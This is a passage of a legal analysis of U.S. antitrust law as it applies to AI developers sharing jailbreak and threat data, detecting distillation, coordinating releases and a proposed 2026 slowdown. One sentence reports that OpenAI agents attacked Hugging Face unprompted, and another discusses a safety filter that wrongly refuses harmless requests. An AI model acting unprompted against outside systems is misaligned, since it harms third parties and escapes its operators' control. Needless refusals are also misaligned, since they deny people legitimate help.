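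The standards route does not fit the effort in its current form. Anthropic invited comments by email from academia, civil society and others, but commenters cannot vote or appeal. The Forum has the problems of any closed group, and balance is especially important here because the companies would be grading flaws in their own products. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave complains that this already happens: developers listen to outside researchers who report jailbreaks, but dispute the severity of those jailbreaks and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies before release. A qualifying standards body would have to give such researchers a real say in the scale, including the right to appeal when the companies outvoted them.

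## Sharing vulnerabilities and threats: the Frontier Model Forum agreement

A severity scale for jailbreaks helps little unless developers learn about each other's jailbreaks. In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange that kind of information. Most of what the Forum describes fits purpose (F) of the Act. The hard case is distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, because preventing it can mean exchanging customer data or refusing to serve customers.

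### What the members agreed

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into frontier models or manipulate them, including who the attackers may be and how they work.
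- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum can receive the information. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The Forum also plans to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members.

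The Frontier Model Forum agreement does not require anyone to share information. In Meserole (2026), *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, the Forum's executive director called it a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". However, it limits what recipients can do with the information, so it probably counts as a contract under section 4302.

To reduce antitrust risk, the Forum spent about a year working with its members' technical experts and lawyers to define a narrow scope and set up legal protections. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations and creating training data to close a known safety gap. A member could not use a competitor's report to plan a sales campaign. These limits should not trigger exclusion (3), because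 they stop members from misappropriating what others contribute.

Outsiders know little about how the agreement works in practice. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in November that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear.

### What the members have shared

Before the agreement, the Forum had tried a simpler approach, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats.

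By February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a defender or an attacker. In May the Forum said that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it did not describe any of them or say how many items the members had exchanged. It is therefore hard to tell how often they use the channel.

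### No sign of a notification

The Forum does not appear to have notified the government under the Act. A web search finds no Federal Register notice that names it. This is fairly good evidence, because the agencies must publish a notice within 30 days of receiving a notification unless the venture withdraws the notification first. It is not conclusive, since a search can miss a notice.

If the Forum never filed, its members lack the limit on damages. The 90-day period for filing notice of the original agreement expired by the end of June 2025. The members could sign a new agreement when they admit other companies and file notice of that one, but a plaintiff would argue that the venture began in 2025 and that new signatures do not restart the 90-day period. It would be safer to file notice of a new programme with its own written agreement, such as a joint study of distillation.

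Secrecy is not a good reason to avoid filing, because the Forum would not have to describe any jailbreaks. The U.S. Congress required the published notice to describe the planned work only "in general terms", and the agencies must keep the rest of the filing confidential.

### Whether collecting, exchanging and analysing must go together

Purpose (F) is "the collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information". The word "and" suggests that a venture must aim to do all three. Elsewhere in the list, Congress wrote "or" when one activity was enough, as in "development or testing" in purpose (B). The Act also uses "and" to join the five attributes that define a standards development organization, and such a body must have all five.

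Under a looser reading, Congress was just describing how such work usually goes, with one party collecting information and passing it on for another to study. A venture that only exchanged information would then still qualify. A court could accept this reading, but a developer would be unwise to depend on it.

The Forum's agreement should meet the definition either way. The definition covers a "group of activities", so a single company does not have to collect, exchange and analyse the information. Suppose Microsoft collects 200 jailbreaks and sends them to the other five members, and each tests them on its own models. Together, the companies have done all three. Their tests are also experiments under purpose (A), which does not list those three steps.

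An alert service has a weaker claim to joint venture status. If companies only forward warnings, and security staff use them only to block an attacker, it is hard to identify any analysis. The members could strengthen their claim by having someone study the alerts for common causes and share the findings with them.

### Research information and security operations

The Act does not define "research information", but a jailbreak easily qualifies. It is a repeatable way to make a model misbehave, so other scientists can try it, measure how often it works and investigate why. A jailbreak that is already known still qualifies, since scientists routinely exchange known results.

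Incident reports are harder to classify. Suppose OpenAI tells the other members that criminals used 40 of its accounts to write ransomware, and lists the accounts. That is mainly a record of a security operation. The report may also explain how the criminals got the model to write the ransomware, which is research information. A cautious company would share the explanation and leave out the list unless the joint study needed it.

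The developers have a second argument, because purpose (F) also covers "production information". A company that runs a chatbot for customers is arguably producing a service. Its records of what goes wrong would then be production information, like a battery maker's records of fires. But if this argument succeeds, exclusion (5) would also apply. Because the chatbot is not the venture's own production, the developers could exchange only the details that the venture reasonably requires.

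Some information about threats, such as the internet address a hacker uses, may be neither research nor production information. If the recipients want the address only to keep the hacker out, it is doubtful that purpose (F) covers the exchange. However, Congress created separate antitrust protection for sharing some cybersecurity information in 2015.

The Forum separates information sharing from incident response (containing an incident and recovering from it). The Act supports the same distinction. If developers promised to suspend a service together until an attack was over, that would go beyond exchanging information, and exclusion (2) would apply.

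### What the members can tell each other

Exclusions (1), on commercial information, and (5), on production outside the venture, do not cover information that is "reasonably required to carry out the purpose of such venture". The test is whether the venture needs the information, so an unnecessary exchange of either kind of information is excluded even if the Forum limits how it is used. Those limits are still useful evidence of an honest purpose.

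A court would probably look at the particular research the members had agreed to do. The members cannot make everything they share necessary by describing their purpose as "keeping AI safe". The Forum's three narrow categories make it easier to explain why the members need a given item.

| Information | Exclusion at issue | Does the venture reasonably require it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak and its fix | (5) | Yes, in enough detail for members to test and repair their own models | Plainly qualifies |
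| A dangerous-capability result | (5) | Yes for the danger and the test method; no for the model's other scores | Plainly qualifies if limited to the danger |
| Training computing power | (1) and (5) | Not for fixing flaws; perhaps for studying how dangerous abilities grow with computing power | Usually outside; doubtful for such a study |
| A planned release date | (1) | No | Outside |
| Customer account data | (1) | Perhaps for details that identify suspected attackers; no for spending or contract terms | Doubtful for suspected attackers; otherwise outside |

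A fix can reveal how its owner builds safeguards. Suppose Anthropic stops a jailbreak by training a filter on 5,000 examples of it. The other members need to know the method and may need the examples, but not how Anthropic did the rest of Claude's safety training. Sharing should also stay voluntary, because a duty to hand over existing fixes would raise the same problem under exclusion (3) that alignment techniques do, and a duty to install them would fall under exclusion (6).

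Dangerous-capability results need more care. If Google finds that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through growing a virus, the other members need to know which steps the model made easier and how Google tested it, but not that the model is also much better at programming, which would help them plan their own products. The Forum has already proposed that companies sort the results of biological safety tests into three tiers, publishing some information, giving some only to trusted experts, and keeping the rest private. The tiers are meant partly to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but they would also help companies hold back commercial details.

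The amount of computing power used to train a model is sensitive because competitors can use it to estimate the training cost. For example, if a company reveals that it used 100 million chip-hours and chips rent for about $2 an hour, competitors can estimate that training cost roughly $200 million. A study of how dangerous abilities grow with computing power would need some measure of it, but rough ranges or figures for old models might be enough. If so, the study would not reasonably require the exact numbers.

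Outsiders can also forecast AI models' abilities without access to companies' secrets. Meserole told Congress about researchers who, in early 2025, used the trend in scores on a programming benchmark to predict that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, so the forecast was a little high but useful.

A company can send every warning as soon as possible without knowing when its competitors will release their models. This weakens the best argument for sharing release dates, which is that a company could hurry its warning if it knew that a competitor was about to launch a model with the same flaw.

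### Why distillation is a competition problem as well as a security problem

Distillation is often legitimate. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and that developers now commonly use distillation to create training data. She called the practice largely legitimate as long as the researchers are not trying to build a commercial competitor to the company whose model they use.

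American developers object to industrial-scale distillation that breaks their terms of service. Meserole calls this "adversarial distillation" and warns that the new model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the new model's developers then release it for anyone to download, criminals can use those abilities. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model.

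Meserole also told Congress that foreign models now take about four to six months to match American ones, down from 12 to 18. He thought distillation was part of the reason. He may be right, but the shrinking gap does not prove it, and he runs an organisation for the companies that distillation hurts.

Those companies have an obvious commercial interest in stopping distillation, because distilled models compete with theirs. At the June hearing where Meserole appeared, another witness, Jack Cable of the software security company Corridor, said that American companies use Chinese models because they perform best, and that no American developer offers a frontier model with downloadable weights (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). If joint action against distillation made the Chinese models worse, some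 of those American users would be harmed and might sue. The developers could reply that they were only stopping customers from breaking their contracts, which is a good answer if they have identified the right customers.

### Studying how to detect it

An account used for distillation and a university group running a benchmark may both send an enormous number of varied questions and save all the answers. Telling them apart is a research problem, and a contract between developers to work on it together plainly qualifies under purposes (A) and (F). They could compare patterns of use, build a detector, and test it on records without the customers' names.

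They can also study countermeasures, for example by testing whether small changes to a model's answers make those answers less useful for training another model. Each company must stay free to decide whether to use the results, since a promise to change its own product would fall under exclusion (6).

### Exchanging account indicators

Detection may require companies to compare information about particular accounts. Just Security cites a list from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, of what they could usefully share: "account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns, and hashed prompts". Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two companies can compare codes without showing each other the prompts. If the codes match, the prompts are almost certainly the same.

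Suppose a laboratory opens 3,000 accounts, split evenly among three developers, and sends 1,000 questions from each account. It collects three million answers, but no single account looks unusual. The developers might see the pattern only if they share information with each other.

It is still doubtful whether the exchange qualifies. If the developers use the indicators to improve a shared detector, they have a good argument that the indicators are research information. If they use them only to decide which accounts to close, the exchange looks like security operations. A customer's identity also arguably relates to "sales" or "distribution", so exclusion (1) applies unless the venture reasonably requires that information. A list of suspicious accounts could meet that standard, but a full customer list or the amount each suspect spends could not.

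A plaintiff might also argue that exclusion (2), read literally, covers any exchange about customers. But that reading would leave very little meaning in exclusion (1)'s permission to exchange necessary sales information.

Developers could improve their chances of qualifying under the Act by sending hashed indicators to an independent organisation that reports only the matches. Each company would then learn that an account it already suspected had also appeared elsewhere, but would learn nothing about its competitors' other customers.

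If the Act did not cover the exchange, ordinary antitrust law might still allow it. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), builders could reserve cement for one job with several manufacturers, then take far more than the job needed when prices rose. The manufacturers exchanged details of these contracts to catch the cheating, and the Supreme Court held this lawful. The Court also accepted their exchange of the names of customers who were late in paying, because each manufacturer still decided for itself whether to give a customer credit.

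### Jointly refusing customers

Developers could also agree that when one of them identifies a distiller, all of them will close the distiller's accounts. That agreement restricts each company's "provision" of a service, so exclusion (2) puts it outside the definition of a joint venture, no matter how strong the evidence against the customer is.

Outside the Act, courts sometimes treat a joint refusal to deal as per se illegal. The Supreme Court said in 1985 that they should not do so automatically, and that it matters whether the group has market power or controls something competitors need to compete. This would not reassure the leading developers much, because distillers want access to the strongest models and only a few companies can provide it.

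A shared blacklist also has a practical drawback, because every company would repeat one company's mistake. If a detector misclassified a university's benchmarking as distillation, the university would lose access to every leading model at once. When each company decides for itself, the university can go to another developer while it appeals.

Each developer can close accounts that break its own terms, and it can take a competitor's warning into account when it decides, as the cement manufacturers did. To show that they have no hidden agreement, developers should not recommend a response in their warnings, and each should check the evidence itself and record the reasons for its decision.

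### How far the members felt able to go

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by April 2026. Two months later, Meserole told the House subcommittee that antitrust law had forced the Forum to take "a fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation. He also said, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it."

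The two accounts are compatible if the companies were sharing limited information about detection and none about countermeasures. Meserole's version is the better evidence, since he was speaking publicly under oath about his own organisation. But he had a reason to stress the legal obstacles, because in his written testimony he asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, particularly about distillation.

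The Act's definition covers joint research on both detection and countermeasures, so the members were more cautious than it requires. But their lawyers had reason to worry, because no court has decided what "research information" means, and without a notification the companies would face triple damages if they lost an antitrust suit.

The White House promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against distillation, and a bill introduced in July would protect some of that coordination. But the Forum's members do not have to wait for Congress before starting the research. They could sign a short agreement to study detection and countermeasures, exclude decisions about customers from it, and notify the government within 90 days of signing.

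## Shared release and deployment policies

Most of a shared release policy falls under exclusion (2) because it would limit each developer's freedom to decide whom it serves. A joint study of distillation does not limit that freedom.

### What each developer has promised on its own

The large developers have separate safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each describes the dangerous abilities the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it plans to use if a model has them. Some state laws now require large developers to publish a framework.

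The frameworks resemble each other, but each company wrote its own and can change it independently. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Reacting to a competitor is not an agreement with it. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour was not enough to show an agreement. Similar frameworks alone therefore do not make developers a joint venture, and the developers have little need to form one.

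### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

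The two-page accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
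- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The six companies also promised to hold regular meetings, at which they would work out common safety standards and good practice.

The accord is partly a set of promises to the government. The President signed it, and his officials later set the deadline for hiring auditors. But it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The President told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

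The pledge also looks like an agreement among rivals. The six executives signed the same document, and their companies need each other's help to keep the promise to hold meetings. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to". By contrast, under the arrangement in giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies give the government early versions of their models to test, which each can do regardless of what the other two do.

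Courts have found agreements on less evidence than signatures on the same page. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. There was no proof that the distributors had discussed it with each other, but the Supreme Court held that it was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and then took part. The President's signature doesn't give the companies immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Court said that even tacit official approval would not have made it legal.

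None of the Act's listed purposes fits the four layers of control. The six companies have promised to run their own businesses in a certain way, but they are not studying anything together, although a developer that monitors its own model may well be studying observable facts. The words "morally binding" also suggest that nobody meant to create a legal obligation, in which case there is no "contract" for section 4302 to protect.

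The regular meetings come closer to qualifying as a joint venture. If the companies use them to compare test methods and records of past incidents, purposes (A) and (F) fit, and a short written contract would bring the work under section 4302. Exclusion (2) applies if the companies use the meetings to decide when each of them may release a model.

So far, the six companies have lost little by being outside the Act. The four layers include no capability threshold or waiting period, and it is hard to see how a customer could lose money because OpenAI hired an auditor.

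### How exclusion (2) applies to a release

Exclusion (2) covers any agreement or conduct "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" a party's marketing, distribution or provision of a product, process or service. A developer provides a service when it sells access to a model through an API, and distributes a product when it lets people download the model's weights, the numbers the model uses to compute its output.

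Releasing a model for free does not avoid the exclusion. Before 1993, the exclusion covered only "production or marketing", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, and a developer could have argued that giving away a finished model was neither. That argument no longer works because the text now includes "distribution" and "provision".

An agreement among three developers to give every university free access to their best models would also be excluded from the Act's definition of a joint venture, because it would be "requiring" provision.

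### Where exclusion (8) leaves room

Exclusion (8), the catch-all, covers agreements that restrict or require a party's participation in "any unilateral or joint activity", but only if the venture's purpose does not reasonably require the restriction. In a deployment policy, it would mainly apply to what a company does with a model internally.

Suppose two developers want to test whether office workers notice when a new model gives them subtly wrong advice. They need workers who have never used the model, so they agree to keep it out of their own finance and legal departments for six weeks. Nobody outside the companies loses access, so the agreement probably does not restrict "provision". The experiment reasonably requires the restriction, so exclusion (8) does not apply. If the developers also kept the model from their own researchers, they would be restricting other research and development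 and would have to meet the narrower misappropriation test in exclusion (3).

Developers could not defend a delayed release in the same way. Selling a model is also a "unilateral activity", but exclusion (2) would still apply, and it has no exception for conduct necessary to the research.

### Five clauses for a release agreement

Suppose three developers are worried about models that could help someone make a biological weapon. They are considering five clauses, which the table lists from mildest to strictest.

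| Clause | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The developers study past releases together and publish what worked | Plainly qualifies | "Systematic study" in purpose (A) |
| They recommend a level of danger above which nobody should release a model without a tested filter | Doubtful | "Otherwise involving" in exclusion (2) |
| They promise each other to follow the recommendation | Outside | "Restricting" in exclusion (2) |
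| Each keeps a new model off the market until a joint test of it is finished | Outside | "Restricting" in exclusion (2), with no exception for need |
| For three months, each offers a new model only to approved customers | Outside | "Distribution" and "provision" in exclusion (2) |

### Studying and recommending

A joint study of good practice could compare how long each company tested its past models, which safeguards it used, and what went wrong after release. Purpose (F) also covers the exchange of these records. The developers should leave out plans for future releases, because they don't need them to learn from past ones.

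The recommendation combines a scientific finding with advice about what companies ought to sell, and the two need to be considered separately. Suppose a joint trial finds that 10 of 100 beginners can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure without a model's help, and 40 of 100 can with it. That result is the scientific finding, and a contract to produce it plainly qualifies under the Act. The advice is that nobody should release such a model without a filter.

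Joint advice about releases is best understood as the conclusion of a study, as long as each developer stays free to ignore it. Doctors who run a trial together normally say what they think other doctors should do with the results. Read literally, however, the statute also treats such advice as conduct "otherwise involving" the provision of a product or service. No court has interpreted these words, so it is doubtful which reading is correct.

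If developers recommend a threshold, their behaviour afterwards would matter as much as the wording of the recommendation. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a local lawyers' association published a list of suggested minimum fees. The Supreme Court treated the list as price fixing because lawyers followed it and could expect professional discipline if they did not. The Court said a purely advisory list would raise a different question. Developers who recommend a threshold should therefore not meet later to ask a member why it ignored the recommendation.

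### Promising to follow the recommendation

A mutual promise to apply the threshold restricts what each party provides. This is true even if all three developers already have the same threshold in their own frameworks, because the promise takes away their freedom to change it. The promise also serves none of the listed purposes. Purpose (D) would not cover it even if release counted as the last step in producing a service, because the members produce these models separately, not through the venture.

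A softer version, in which each developer agrees to publish an explanation if it releases a model above the threshold, has a better chance of falling within the Act. The developers would still be free to release such models, and they could say that they need the explanations to study whether the threshold is in the right place. If a court treated the duty to explain as an "other activity", the duty could pass the test in exclusion (8), but if the court thought that the duty involved the provision of the model, exclusion (2) would apply. The clause's legal status is doubtful, but it would create some of the public pressure the developers want without a binding limit.

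Outside the Act, a plaintiff would call the binding promise an output restriction and ask the court to condemn it as per se illegal. Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to do this when they have little experience with a type of agreement, or when an industry could not offer its product without some cooperation between competitors. Both exceptions come from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, which the NCAA still lost under the rule of reason. A capability threshold would certainly be new to the courts, but it would be harder to show that AI models could not exist without one.

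*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would also weigh against the developers' safety argument. The engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves because, they said, low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. One expert the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 thought that this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing lost competition against safety at all. Another recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

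Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, possibly in a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. A letter would suit the recommendation and the duty to explain, because their risk depends on details that it could settle. It would not suit an urgent decision about a model that is ready to launch.

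### Withholding a model until a joint test is finished

The developers have their best argument for coverage when the hold on release is short and is part of a valid experiment.

Suppose a venture's members want to know how long 50 skilled attackers need to jailbreak a new model that none of them has seen. If the test takes two weeks and the owner puts the model on sale on the third day, people will post working jailbreaks online, the attackers can copy them, and the result will be worthless. Delaying the release is then as necessary to the experiment as the computers. Purpose (C) covers the testing of "prototypes", which are not normally on sale during testing. Congress also wrote in 1993 that it wanted to promote innovation, and waiting two weeks for a useful result adds little to the months spent building the model.

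The argument that a hold on release serves the experiment is a good one about purpose, but proving it shows only that the hold would qualify if no exclusion applied. Exclusion (2) covers agreements that restrict the provision of a product, and a promise not to sell a model for two weeks is such an agreement.

Purpose (C) still has meaning on this reading. The experiment requires keeping the model off the market for two weeks, but it does not require the owner to promise to do so. Companies routinely test prototypes before deciding for themselves when to sell the product.

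The contract could say that the test runs for 14 days or until the owner releases the model, whichever comes first. The owner could then launch on the third day, and the others could stop work. A strict reader could still say that this term "involves" a release, but it does not control anything the owner sells. If the owner had to pay the others $5 million for launching early, however, the contract would restrict the release in practice, and exclusion (2) would apply.

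Developers who insist on a binding hold would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, which is more flexible here than the Act. Courts generally apply the rule of reason to a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Under that rule, a 14-day hold to run a genuine test is much more likely to be upheld than an open-ended promise to withhold dangerous models.

Companies could also agree to longer holds to help the government. A 2026 executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before the release of new frontier models, and Just Security notes that earlier reports had mentioned 90 days. Some companies might be willing to give 90 days if their competitors did the same. Each can offer the extra time on its own, but a mutual promise would keep every member's model off the market for 60 more days. Exclusion (2) would apply to that promise even though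 the government wanted the access. According to Just Security, antitrust fears would probably prevent such an agreement.

A bill introduced in July 2026 would protect some coordinated delays in releasing models. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before acting and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith.

### Letting trusted customers in first

Two developers have already limited the first release of a powerful model without needing to promise a competitor anything. Anthropic gave trusted partners a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and they used it to strengthen their defences. OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 to what it called a "small group of trusted partners".

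Just Security explains why developers might want a shared release policy. Limiting access makes both direct misuse and distillation harder, but a Chinese laboratory needs only one good model to copy. If Anthropic and Google restrict their new models for three months and OpenAI sells a comparable one to everybody, the laboratory can copy OpenAI's. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, was preparing a report on whether limited releases could partly rebuild the American lead. That lead is short enough that a three-month delay could matter. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

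The agreement would still be outside the definition because it restricts who each company provides its model to. Just Security itself warns that it could resemble an output restraint and so be illegal per se. The agreement would also harm customers, since a small security company not on the approved list would have to protect its clients for three months with a weaker model than its larger competitors use.

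The details of a shared release policy could create further legal problems. If the developers divided the approved customers between them, with one taking banks and another taking hospitals, they would be allocating a market, and exclusion (4) would apply. If they compared customer lists to decide whom to approve, exclusion (1) would require them to explain why a research venture needed that information.

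A government request also does not settle whether the developers have an agreement with one another. If officials separately ask three developers to give trusted partners access first and each accepts, the developers have promised each other nothing. But if they accept only after assuring one another that all three will do it, a plaintiff can challenge that agreement.

Developers could work together to study how to recognise a trustworthy customer, or to measure how much a limited release slows distillation, and publish the results. Each developer would then choose its own customers.

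### A safeguard that members build together

The Act helps developers share a safeguard more than it helps them share a rule. Suppose the same three developers build a classifier, a smaller AI model that reads requests to a chatbot and blocks any for help with biological weapons. Purpose (D) covers producing it, and purpose (E) covers testing it. They can train it in a data centre that one of them already owns, because exclusion (7) permits the use of existing facilities for a new product.

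The exception in exclusion (2)(A) then lets the members share out what the venture itself has produced, on the venture's terms, so all three developers can take a copy. It would not cover a filter that one of them had built alone before the project began.

To get the lower damages for joint production, the developers must also meet the conditions in section 4306. The main production facilities must be in the United States or its territories. Every member, and anyone who controls it, must be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats Americans in such ventures no worse than its own people. Three American companies that trained the classifier mainly in a Norwegian data centre could therefore still face triple damages for producing it.

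Smaller developers might need the classifier more than the three that built it. Offering it to them as a paid service would be marketing to outsiders, which exclusion (2)(A) does not cover. Exclusion (2)(C) permits the licensing of intellectual property developed through a venture with a written agreement, so the members could license the classifier's code and any patents or trade secrets in it. Copyright protection for a model's weights is less certain, so they might prefer to license the whole package as a trade secret, but that would not work if they also wanted to publish it.

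A duty to install the classifier in every product is outside the Act's definition of a joint venture. It would require each developer to provide its chatbot in a particular form, which exclusion (2) covers, and to build it that way, which exclusion (6) covers. The exception for distribution among the parties lets a developer receive the classifier but does not cover a requirement to install it.

The duty would also remove a choice that customers care about. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, a chatbot that receives 10 million of them a day would refuse 100,000, many from biology students and doctors. One developer might accept this, while another might use a less sensitive setting and have its staff review the doubtful cases. If all three had to use the same setting, a doctor whose request was wrongly blocked could not get a better answer by switching to another developer's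 chatbot.

A licence that allowed members to use the classifier only at its strictest setting would be harder to judge. Exclusion (2)(C) permits licensing, and most licences have conditions, but this one would control how each developer's chatbot responds to customers. It is doubtful that the licensing exception covers such a condition. The venture can avoid the problem by distributing the classifier with a default setting that members can change.

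Leaving installation voluntary also has a safety advantage. If every leading chatbot relied on the same classifier, an attacker who found a way past it could use that method on all of them.

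## A coordinated slowdown: the proposals and lawsuit of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers publicly supported slowing down the work that produces their models. This is broader than a release policy, which limits what developers do with models they have already trained. A binding agreement to slow down falls outside the Act's definition of a joint venture, because it restricts research and production that each company does on its own.

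### From an essay to a lawsuit

By June, the Anthropic Institute had written that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The statement appeared in an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thought a coordinated pause might be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

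In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that people in the industry increasingly believed a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

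On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He did not want companies to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

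1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step raises antitrust problems, as Amodei acknowledged. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

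Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly said they agreed with Amodei's assessment, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably that day. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but did not think the companies had to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

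Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their main allegations, that the companies made their agreement largely in public on 12 September, after starting to form it with the July statement, and that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

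If a slowdown made a monthly subscription worth $2 less to each of 10 million subscribers for six months, they would lose $120 million and could collect $360 million in treble damages. The court does not appear to have ruled on the subscribers' claims by early December 2026, when the case was eleven weeks old.

### Whether the companies agreed to slow down

The subscribers have to prove an agreement. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes their theory as a public agreement, which is unusual because competitors who fix prices normally try to hide their agreement. Agreeing with a competitor's opinion is different from promising to train fewer models, and Altman's quoted reply set no limit or date.

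The July statement is also weak evidence, because its signers were petitioning the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not stop competitors from campaigning together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals.

The companies' later conduct may matter more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI also wants to pace its development. The subscribers could argue that the companies were carrying out the September deal. The companies would reply that each had its own reasons, and under *Twombly* similar behaviour is not enough to show an agreement. Private messages about how long each company planned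 to wait would be much better evidence than anything in the essays.

The FTC could challenge an invitation to collude without showing that anyone accepted it. In 2006 it charged the advertising company Valassis with inviting its only rival to collude, after Valassis's chief executive used a call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war. The agency relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which private plaintiffs cannot use.

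If the court found an agreement, the NCRPA would give the companies little help. Section 4302 protects the making or performing of a contract, and an essay followed by a few approving posts would be hard to call a contract. If the companies argued that it was one, they would concede the agreement that the subscribers have to prove. They would also have trouble limiting the damages, because the subscribers sued within a week, which left little time for a notification to take effect before the suit.

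### Why a slowdown is excluded

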